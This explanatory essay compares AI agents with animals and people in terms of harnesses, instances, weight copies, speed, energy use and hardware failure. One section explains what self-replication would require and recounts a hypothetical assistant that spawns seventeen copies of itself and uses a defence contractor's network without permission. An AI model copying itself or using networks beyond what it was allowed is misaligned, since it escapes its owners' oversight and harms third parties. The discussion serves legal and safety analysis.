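# Continuous operation, parallel work and network distribution in AI agents: how software agents differ from living ones, and what follows for safety

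## What is a software agent, and how does it differ from a living one?

A software agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it take actions, receive the results and choose the next action. Companies use such agents to write code, search the web and deal with customers. Definitions vary mainly in how much detail they give. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes and may delegate work to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

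Software agents differ from people and animals in ways that have little to do with how clever they are. The chips they run on do not tire, and one trained model can run as many agents at once, on machines in different cities. Some people conclude that software agents will be harder to control than any living thing. Others point out that an agent on its owner's servers leaves records and needs the owner's electricity, which no animal does. Both arguments depend on what is running, and where, when an agent works.

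### One agent, one small task

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, handles a small task. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to the README, the text file that introduces a software project. The diagram shows how the program's parts fit together.

The program on the user's computer is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness contains no AI model itself. It first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. The prompt holds general instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs commands on the computer), a note of which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The harness then sends the prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers.

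Those servers hold the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Today's models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of connected nodes. Each weight is the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the final weights are saved as a set of files. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

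Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The server converts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model processes and generates, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, the server picks one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added. Each new token requires a full pass through the network, and the weights stay the same throughout.

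In Bolin's example, the model first outputs a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it on the user's computer, adds the printed text to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back for another round of inference. This loop continues until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool request. In this case, the message reports a new diagram of the client/server architecture. When the user replies that the bike shed is missing, the harness sends the entire history again, with this reply at the end.

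This resending is partly wasteful. If every step adds the same amount of text, then *n* steps transmit 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units, so a hundred steps transmit 5,050 units, although the finished history contains only 100. OpenAI's servers reduce the computation by reusing earlier calculations for the unchanged part of the prompt. Codex still resends the history so that each request contains everything the model needs and the server does not have to keep the user's conversation between requests.

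The history must fit in the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one inference call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and use the window up, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version. Whatever falls outside the window has no effect on what the model does next, so an agent "remembers" yesterday's work only if the harness includes some record of it in the model's input today. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines agents on a social network for AI agents only, which run on a harness named OpenClaw. For one typical agent, about 25,300 tokens of fixed material were in the window before any post from the network arrived, and a 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. If a memory file was too long for its allowance, OpenClaw cut off the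 excess, which then had no effect on that call.

The harness also determines when the loop runs. Codex waits for a person to type something, while an always-on agent stays active or starts itself on a schedule, without a person starting each task. Both can use the same model.

The word "harness" has no settled meaning. *SIA* (2026) uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for everything in an agent that is fixed code rather than weights. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for assembling the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for the software that runs it afterwards. The broader sense is more convenient for comparing agents with animals, because it separates what training produced from what somebody programmed around it.

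### Instances and copies

An instance is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and history. If a second user sends a request to the same servers while the first is still waiting for a reply, the same weights serve both users in separate instances. Neither instance can access the other's history unless software passes it on. An instance may also start other instances, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task.

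Successive steps of one conversation with a language model can run on different servers, and a single chip can work on several conversations at once, so an instance of the model is not simply a computer with an agent inside. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) make this point in *Where is the Mind?*, which is about which part of a language model, if any, would count as a mind. In an example they take from the philosopher David Chalmers, the first step runs in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. They separate the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation regardless of hardware. "Instance" without an adjective usually means the virtual kind.

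During inference, the model also stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin rely heavily on these results to argue that an instance is a real unit and more than a transcript. The results matter less for the practical question of what has to survive a breakdown, because a server that has lost them can recalculate them from the same text and weights, though this takes some time and money.

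A copy of the weights, unlike an instance, is a duplicate of the weight files on another machine, from which new instances can start. Suppose one copy serves a thousand instances. Closing a session ends one of them, while wiping the files and whatever the chips have loaded from them ends all thousand and prevents any more from starting. If there is a second copy in another building, wiping the first still ends its thousand sessions, but new ones can start from the second within minutes, provided the hardware is ready. Instances that run from the same copy therefore share a single point of failure, however many there are, which even two instances avoid if they run from separate copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) refers to this situation when it notes that the end of one instance need not be the end of all.

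Copying an agent's weights does not copy its work. In the README example, the weights are on OpenAI's servers and the history is on the user's computer. Someone who took only the weights could start a new instance with the same skills but no record of the diagram, and the history alone is just a text file. To move elsewhere and carry on where it left off, an agent would need both, plus a harness and chips with enough memory to run the model. Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, therefore involves much more than sending a file.

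Anyone can copy an open-weight model, because its weights are available to download and run. Its developer therefore cannot know how many copies exist. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the network.

These conditions make agents hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, with help from several other companies' models. Months later, federal investigators want to know which of them used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies are eighteen agents or one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use the case to argue that the law needs ways to tie each action to a responsible person and to tell agents apart. They also write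 that AIs can copy, split, merge and vanish "at will". This overstates what an agent like Codex can do, because Codex runs only while somebody's harness keeps sending requests and somebody's servers keep answering them.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Unlike software, what a brain learns is tied to its hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, gave this kind of computation its usual name in 2022, calling it mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Kleiner (2024) quotes and analyses the passage in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. Hinton considered hardware in which the connections, and the way components respond to a signal, vary from unit to unit. A network that learns on such a device learns to use its peculiarities, so the values it learns are useless on any other device. Similarly, what a person knows is in the connections of one particular brain,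 and nobody can read out the strengths of those connections and load them into another brain.

A digital computer avoids this by design. Each family of chips has an instruction set, a fixed list of elementary operations that every chip in the family carries out with the same result, whatever its internal design. Kleiner builds a definition on this idea. A computation is immortal if and only if it consists of operations from some reference class, in some order and combination, and it is mortal if no such class exists. An immortal computation therefore requires a machine that can perform its reference operations, but not any particular machine. Weights are numbers that such programs read, so they can move between machines as freely as the programs. As Hinton notes, the knowledge therefore survives when the hardware fails.

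Making every chip behave alike takes energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware could be much more efficient if it used its own physics to do the calculation instead of imitating the calculation digitally. Manufacturing differences would then affect the result, and each network would be tied to the device on which it learned. *Mortal Computation* (2023) treats this as acceptable and suggests that human-level AI may require it. This is still a proposal, and the agents of 2026 run on digital chips. The review also notes that the learning methods best suited to the more efficient hardware do not necessarily match the standard method on digital chips.

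Calling a file "immortal" means only that the knowledge in it can outlive a given machine. Someone still has to keep the file, pay for the electricity and own a chip that can run it. The term also doesn't cover the history of an instance, which is lost if nobody stores it.

### Two lists of differences

Writers on AI had catalogued the advantages of digital minds well before anyone could download one. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorts them under four headings:

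- Hardware: faster step-by-step processing, more parallel processing and more memory.
- Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules (parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information) and motivations that the mind can alter.
- Cooperation: copying, perfect cooperation between copies, clearer communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps: biases that come from limited computing power or false assumptions, the habit of treating other minds as if they were human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful.

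AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten advantages from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a combined item covering reliability, lifespan and sensors. Five concern software: ease of editing, ease of duplication, coordination of goals among copies, shared memory, and new modules, senses and algorithms.

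Both lists predate today's language models. Sotala was thinking of "uploads", human minds transferred to a computer, and of general AI designed on computer science principles. Bostrom takes several of his examples from simulated brains. Neither list describes a system that learns from vast amounts of text and then acts through a harness, so each item needs checking against current agents.

The table compares one person with one agent of 2026. The figures for neurons, processors and human fatigue come from a passage by Bostrom that AI Impacts reprints, and the timetable for raising a child comes from Sotala.

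| | A human | A software agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors run at about two billion cycles a second, but each token takes a full pass through the network |
| Energy | Food | Electricity |
| Rest | Tires after a few hours of work and has to sleep | Chips do not tire, but the context window fills up |
| Reproduction | Nine months of gestation, then close to two or three decades before productive work | A new instance starts from existing weights; a new copy of the weights needs a file transfer and suitable hardware |
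| Sharing of knowledge | Speech, writing and teaching | All instances start with what is in the weights; later experience passes between them as text, or through further training |
| Location | One body in one place | Harness, history and weights can be on different machines |
| Death | The brain's knowledge goes with the body | Ending an instance leaves the weights intact; the model lasts as long as any copy does |

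The contrast would look less sharp if the left-hand column described something other than a single animal. A bacterium reproduces by dividing into two nearly identical cells, and some bacteria pass genes directly to neighbouring cells. An ant colony works in many places at once and outlives most of its workers. A firm can run day and night in shifts, open branches on several continents and survive the departure of all its founders. The law treats a corporation as a separate entity that can own property and be sued in its own name, and Arbel and colleagues propose fitting AI agents into that legal form.

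Sotala disagrees with Bach's 2010 argument that corporations, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so that general AI would add to the power of organisations without changing anything in kind. An organisation that takes on more people can do more things at once, but it cannot make any of them think faster. As it grows, it also becomes less efficient, and small groups inside it can use it for their own purposes. A plainer difference is what gets copied. A dividing bacterium passes on its genes, and an ant colony raises each new worker from an egg. A firm that needs a second accountant has to find one and teach her how it keeps its books, whereas a second instance of a model starts with everything the first learned in training.

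## Do software agents think faster than people?

A large language model on a standard server can write roughly a hundred times as fast as a person speaks, though in many jobs it then has to wait for something slower. This advantage is far smaller than the difference in hardware speed. A processor runs about two billion cycles per second and a neuron fires at most 200 times per second, a ratio of ten million. An agent that thought ten million times as fast as a person could do a year of office work in under a second, and no agent in 2026 comes close to that.

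### The hundred-step limit on the brain

In *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, Feldman and his co-authors use reaction times to argue for a limit on how the brain can work. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for a basic operation. At five milliseconds each, a chain of operations that depend on one another can be only about a hundred steps long. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general.

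The brain manages with so few steps because billions of neurons work at the same time. Bostrom, in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, points out that the brain cannot quickly do any calculation that needs a long sequence of operations. In long division, for example, each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by the digit before, so extra neurons do not help.

Some of the delay is chemical. At most connections between neurons, one cell releases a substance that has to drift across a small gap to the next, which takes 0.5 to 1 millisecond, according to the essay *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*.

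Ron Mallon raises two objections to the hundred-step argument in his lecture notes. First, a program that manipulates symbols could also do many operations at once, so the argument does not favour neural networks over other designs. Second, the number of steps depends on how much each step does. For example, clicking "print" is one step for the user but a great many for the computer. The second objection also undermines the ratio of ten million, because a processor core does a few simple arithmetic operations in one cycle, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of other cells before it fires.

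### How large a system can be

Signals also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, conduct at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors work at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Bostrom uses these speeds to estimate how large a system can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way.

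- Along an axon it covers 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, many times that of a human brain.
- At the speed of light it covers 1,500 kilometres, a little under half the diameter of the Moon. The volume is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ times the biological limit.

Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, which reduces the diameter to 1,000 kilometres and the ratio to about 5 × 10¹⁸. This matches the eighteen orders of magnitude in Bostrom's text.

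A language model spread across 1,500 kilometres would be very slow, however. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. If every result had to cross the full distance, the 80 crossings would take 0.4 seconds per token. Ten milliseconds, though short for a person, is a very long time for a chip, so operators normally keep the chips that jointly run one model close together.

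### From clock cycles to tokens

Like the brain, language models rely on parallel work. Within a layer, thousands of calculations run at once. The layers themselves run in order, and so do the two main parts of each layer. The first is attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and the second is a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In Llama 3, which has 80 layers, each token therefore passes through 160 of these parts in sequence, which is in the same range as Feldman's hundred steps.

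*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that chips can process all the tokens of a prompt together, because the whole prompt is available from the start, but can write an answer only one token at a time. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory again and use each one once, so most of the arithmetic units sit idle while the weights arrive.

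*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates how busy a desktop or server processor is when it runs a language model. The processor can do about a trillion arithmetic operations a second but can fetch only about 50 billion bytes a second from main memory, so it would have to do 20 operations per byte to stay busy. Writing a token takes only 4 operations per byte, even with each weight compressed to half a byte. The processor is therefore busy about a fifth of the time, and a faster clock would only increase the share of time it is idle.

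A commenter on the diffusion essay notes that the brain's three-dimensional structure reduces the need to move data over long distances, while a chip has to load its equivalent of the brain's connections in every round of inference.

For a single conversation, the time spent fetching weights gives a simple upper limit:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights*

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read from memory in a second. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token. For example, a model with 70 billion active weights at one byte each might run on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The server splits the weights among the chips, which each read 3.35 terabytes a second in parallel, for a total bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes a second. Each token requires reading all 70 gigabytes of weights, so the server can generate at most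 about 380 tokens a second in one conversation (26,800 / 70 ≈ 383). A processor running at two billion cycles a second goes through more than five million cycles in the time one token takes.

The limit falls as the weights take up more memory. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) uses a model of the same size but with two bytes per weight, or 140 gigabytes in total, which would halve the limit to about 190. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Patel and Singh list Mixtral 8×7B, which has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them at a time. All the weights must be in memory, but the chips read fewer of them per token, so the limit is 3.6 times as high as for a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

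A long history lowers this speed limit, because for each new token the chips must read the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens as well as the weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) includes both when it calculates the shortest possible time per token. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, Patel and Singh put the stored results at 42.9 gigabytes once the history reaches 128,000 tokens. The server in the example would then have to read about 113 gigabytes per token, and its limit would fall from 380 to about 240 tokens per second. An agent can therefore be noticeably slower late in a long task than at the start.

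Actual speeds are lower still. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) tested a model with 1.48 billion weights on a consumer graphics card and reached 200 samples a second, about 63% of the limit of 316. Attention and the overhead of starting each calculation accounted for the gap. A test of one small model on one card is weak evidence about large models, but if the eight-chip server also reached 63% of its limit, it would write about 240 tokens a second with a short history.

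Engineers can also get around this limit. It applies each time the weights are read rather than once per token, so in speculative decoding a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. Some chips hold the weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster than separate memory but has less room. Either method could make a model several times faster without changing the chip's clock speed.

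### How written reasoning adds steps

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it outputs a token. Stored results from earlier tokens do not raise this limit. In an 80-layer model, a later token can use what layer 40 produced for an earlier one, but only from layer 41 onwards, and the chain of steps still ends at layer 80. The last layer's results can reach the first layer only through the token the model has just written.

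Written reasoning uses this route. A model multiplying two long numbers can write down each partial product, read it back as input and continue from there, much as a person does on paper. If it writes a thousand tokens of reasoning and each passes through 80 layers, that makes 80,000 layers in sequence, which takes about 2.6 seconds at 380 tokens a second. A brain that does a hundred steps in half a second would do about 530 in that time, so the model does about 150 times as many. Mallon's point about the size of steps applies here too, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

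Extra reasoning steps delay the answer. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take 26 seconds at 380 tokens a second, and almost 17 minutes at ten tokens a second. A model that generates tokens quickly can therefore take longer to answer than a slower model that needs fewer tokens.

### How fast people are

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five letters to a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so the typist's rate is:

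*2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second*

If the typist has to copy random letters instead, her speed drops sharply.

People are about as slow at tasks that involve hardly any movement, so slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, about 2⁶⁵, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards works out at about 18 bits a second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times as much, and Zheng and Meister regard this gap as unexplained.

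The table compares the bit rates of people and models. The rates for people come from Zheng and Meister. The rates for models are based on three English words for every four tokens, a common rule of thumb, and the same five letters per word and one bit per letter. The row for 145 tokens a second uses the limit that *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates for a model with 7 billion weights on one Nvidia A100, an older chip.

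| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Reading | About 340 to 540 | 28 to 45 |
| Model at 10 tokens a second | 450 | 38 |
| Model at 145 tokens a second | 6,500 | 540 |
| Model at 380 tokens a second | 17,000 | 1,400 |

At its limit, the 70-billion-weight model writes about 140 times as fast as the typist and about 107 times as fast as the speaker. Users may get much slower output. *Human-Less LLM Serving* also considers a service that aims for one token every 100 milliseconds, about as fast as people read. At that rate, the chips' arithmetic units would be idle for over 90% of each step, and operators fill that time by serving other users from the same machine.

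Software agents have a larger lead in reading, because the chips process a prompt in parallel. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, the 7-billion-weight model could read about ten thousand tokens a second. At that speed, it would read a 30,000-word report in about four seconds, while a person would need roughly an hour or more.

### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

The estimate depends on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) counts only what changes the outcome of a task, which includes pressing a different key but not pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) reports about 39 bits a second for the sounds and about 13 for the words. The words are the fairer match for a model's written output, and using the sounds instead would make people look three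 times as fast.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raise a more serious objection. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports their argument that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of the body. On their account, controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", while noting that processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

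Zheng and Meister's example of unconscious processing is about learning. Kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes saw line orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains adapted completely, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain unconsciously absorbs huge amounts of visual detail. But the objection about movement stands, because the example doesn't measure how much information a person processes to stay upright on a rocky path.

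For agents that write code or answer letters, the right comparison is with people's conscious work, and the ten-bit estimate suits that comparison well. It would be a poor guide for comparing a robot with a person at climbing stairs.

A bit rate also doesn't measure how good the thinking is. A model that writes five thousand tokens of mistaken reasoning has a far higher bit rate than a mathematician who spends a morning on a proof and writes three lines. The time taken to finish a task correctly is a better measure, and much of that time may be spent on things other than thinking.

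### Waiting

Suppose a programmer changing a large program spends eight hours thinking and typing, then two hours waiting for automatic tests to run. An agent that thinks and types a hundred times as fast needs about five minutes for the first part, but the tests still take two hours, so it finishes the whole job a little under five times as fast. An agent a thousand times as fast as the programmer would save only about another four minutes. Amdahl's law describes the same effect when someone adds processors to a calculation that can only partly run in parallel.

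An agent loses more of its speed advantage over a person when its tools are slow. In Bolin's README example, the command prints a text file almost instantly, so the model is the slowest step and the agent keeps its full advantage. Tests and simulations can take hours, though faster computers may shorten them.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. If a cell culture takes three days to grow, a faster mind can plan the experiment better and analyse the results sooner, but it still has to wait three days. AI research also involves waiting, because training a leading model takes weeks or months.

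These waits matter for predictions about very fast AI. Sotala describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them and so design the next generation in less time, until they meet a bottleneck such as the time needed to build the computers. A commenter on the diffusion essay is more confident and expects only a few calendar years between the first AI systems with general human-level abilities and "ancient AI civilizations", once manufacturers have removed the weaknesses of today's chips. At a hundred times human speed, ten calendar years would contain a thousand years of thought. That could produce a thousand years of progress in mathematics, where a researcher can get far without outside results, but researchers in biology or chip-making would spend a great deal of that time waiting for such results.

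Even small differences in speed add up. Sotala calculates that a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year, and he expects speed to matter most when decisions are urgent.

People are often the slowest part of an agent's task. An agent that has to ask permission may wait minutes for a reply, or until the next morning. At 380 tokens a second, a model writes in one minute what a person needs at least half an hour to read. If the owner reads everything before the agent continues, the agent loses nearly all of its speed.

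## What takes the place of food and sleep?

An animal has to feed and repair its body whether or not it has anything else to do. The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's power at rest, though it makes up only about 2% of the body's weight. This energy demand limits how large a brain can become, because a bigger one needs more food every day, even when food is scarce. People also tire within hours, sleep for about a third of their lives and make serious mistakes after a night or two without sleep. Over decades, damage builds up faster than the body can repair it.

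A software agent has no body to feed, but its hardware needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians, and someone has to pay for these as well as for the chips. *Position* (2026) describes a data centre as a factory that turns energy into tokens. Two ceilings limit its output:

*tokens per second ≤ the smaller of (computing available ÷ computing per token) and (power delivered ÷ energy per token)*

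Buying more chips helps only if the site has spare power and cooling. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI data centres have already reached the limit of their power supply, and that new power sources take years to plan and build.

### Watts per agent

The power that one agent uses depends mainly on how many others share its server. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by a whole server running a model with 27 billion weights on two GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. With a single agent fixing bugs in real software projects, the server drew 1,406 watts on average, seventy times as much as a human brain. The GPUs used 785 watts and the ordinary processors 333, while fans and power conversion losses accounted for much of the rest. Whenever the agent waited for a command to finish, the GPUs dropped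 from about 800 watts to about 150, but the ordinary processors stayed busy.

The same server drew slightly less, 1,375 watts, when it answered a stream of chat requests and produced a total of 1,494 tokens a second. Luo and colleagues put the number of requests in progress at up to about 20, or 69 watts per request. The number of requests was probably higher, because a single request on this server produced about 48 tokens a second. Reaching the total would take at least 31 requests at once, or at most 44 watts each.

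Sharing saves this much because the chips can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for every conversation in progress. GPUs also draw some power however little they are doing. For one conversation:

*watts = joules per token × tokens per second*

Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for a model with 32 billion weights on one Nvidia B200, a recent GPU, with the server set to handle up to 512 conversations at once. At a reading speed of 10 tokens a second, each conversation uses 1.5 watts. That covers only the GPU. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) attributes 58% of the energy of a typical prompt to Google's Gemini assistant to the AI chips, 25% to the processors and memory around them, 10% to idle spare machines and 8% to the building, mostly for cooling. At the same 58% share, the total would be 2.6 watts per conversation.

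In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested a server with eight H100s that handled one request at a time. Across seven set-ups, energy per token was on average 6.6 times as high as under full load. With a model of 70 billion weights, the GPUs drew 3.2 kilowatts and used 33 joules per token. That works out to 97 tokens a second, about half the maximum that memory bandwidth allows for a model of this size at two bytes per weight.

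| What is running | What the figure counts | Watts each |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Brain only | 20 |
| Human body at rest | Whole body | About 100 |
| One conversation on eight H100s, 70 billion weights | GPUs only | 3,200 |
| One coding agent alone on a two-GPU server, 27 billion weights | Whole server | 1,406 |
| One of 20 to 31 chat requests on the same server | Whole server | 44 to 69 |
| One of up to 512 conversations on a B200, 32 billion weights, at 10 tokens a second | Server, idle machines and building (estimated) | 2.6 |

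Whether a brain or an agent uses less power, or less energy per word, therefore depends on the server's workload. A typist at 120 words a minute uses 10 joules of brain energy per word. The crowded B200 server uses about 0.35 joules per word, and the lone coding agent uses about 78.

Agents also write, and especially read, far more words per task than a person does. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and converted them to a common basis. A short chat answer takes 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about a minute. A programmer's full day of work with coding agents takes 2,150 watt-hours, about as much energy as the programmer eats in a day. The agent figure is much less reliable because it comes from two people's own logs and depends on the energy needed to reread stored text, which no provider discloses. However, direct measurement gives no reason to think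 it is too high. The agent that Luo and colleagues tested used 830 watt-hours per bug, enough to run a brain for 41 hours, though it had a server to itself.

The brain figure in these comparisons leaves out the rest of the body, which the brain needs to work, and the years of growing up. The agent figures leave out chip manufacturing and model training. Meta used 16,384 H100s for 54 days in its Llama 3 training run, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At the full 700 watts each, the GPUs alone would have used 14.9 gigawatt-hours, as much as 4,200 brains use in their first twenty years. But one training run serves all instances of a model, while every person has to grow up separately.

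Electricity is cheap for the owner, but the chips are expensive. At the American household price that Bahi uses, the electricity for the programmer's day of agent use costs 36 cents. Yang and Armour compared four kinds of hardware at equal output and found that the chips cost $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, while running them continuously uses $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year. The price of the chips would cover at least fourteen years of electricity.

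Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks and asked twenty short questions a day, the average power demand would be 63 gigawatts. That is close to the projected demand of all the world's data centres in 2026, and three times what a billion brains use.

### When the hardware fails

Chips break down without warning. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and hardware faults caused 78% of the stops. With eight GPUs to a server, the 419 stops amount to 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for another Meta training job, on about 32,000 GPUs.

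Such faults disrupt training badly because all the chips work in step on one calculation, so a single broken GPU halts the rest. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for useful work. They divide the chips into groups that each hold the whole model, so the other groups keep working while one restarts, which raises the useful share to 80%. The 18-minute figure is uncertain because they call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and the rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs would imply a failure only about every 50 minutes at 100,000.

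Some faulty machines keep running and produce wrong numbers. On the 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven servers, and engineers took several hours to several days to find each cause. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

A running agent depends on far fewer chips than a training run does. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on restoring service after hardware failures, cites failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. If that is the share of servers that fail, a given server fails every 20 to 50 months on average. When it does, the agents running on it stop mid-reply. With a harness like Codex, which keeps the history on the user's computer, another server can take over, and the agent loses only the reply it was writing.

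This works only if another server is free. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research computer, and projected that bigger systems would need 5–20% more capacity than they use. An operator can't safely assume that another cluster's failure rates will apply to their own. Cui found GPU memory to be over thirty times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, whereas memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's job.

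Spare servers do not help if a fault prevents users from reaching any of them. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. The models' servers could have processed the requests, but the requests did not reach them.

### Giving up copies to save energy

Researchers on mortal computation would give up copyable weights, and with them an agent's ability to survive the loss of its server, to reduce energy use. *Mortal Computation*, by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston, starts from the fact that moving a number between a separate memory chip and the processor takes nearly a hundred times as much power as doing arithmetic on it. A brain avoids this transfer because it stores the strength of each connection in the connection itself.

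A memristor crossbar does the same electronically. It is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing, and each resistor's conductance *G*, the ease with which current passes through it, stores one weight. The inputs arrive as voltages *V*, and the currents add up along each output wire:

*I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ*

A grid of resistors can calculate the weighted sums that a neural network depends on without moving the weights. However, the resistors vary slightly from grid to grid, so a network that learns on one grid is mortal in Hinton's sense, meaning that what it has learned is lost when that grid fails.

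Ororbia and Friston also cite Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

*E = k_B T ln 2*

Here *T* is the temperature and *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum is a weak reason to give up copying, because ordinary digital chips can still improve a great deal before they reach it. The B200 uses 0.151 joules per token, which at the minimum would be enough to erase about 5 × 10¹⁹ bits. Bahi notes that Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its typical text prompt in the year to May 2025. Google did not have to give up copyable weights to achieve this.

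Shared servers also weaken the argument about moving data. When one fetch of the weights serves 512 conversations, each conversation accounts for only a small part of the energy used. Mortal hardware would save the most energy in a device that runs a single agent, such as a robot.

Engineers have built parts of this. In 2023, IBM researchers presented chips that calculate inside their memory and used them to turn speech into text, with a network of tens of millions of weights. They had trained the network on ordinary computers and then written the weights into the chips, so it could still be copied. Other groups have trained networks directly on memristor chips, but these networks were small and did simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. These results support the claim that calculating in memory saves energy, but they provide little evidence about whether a large language model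 could learn on such hardware.

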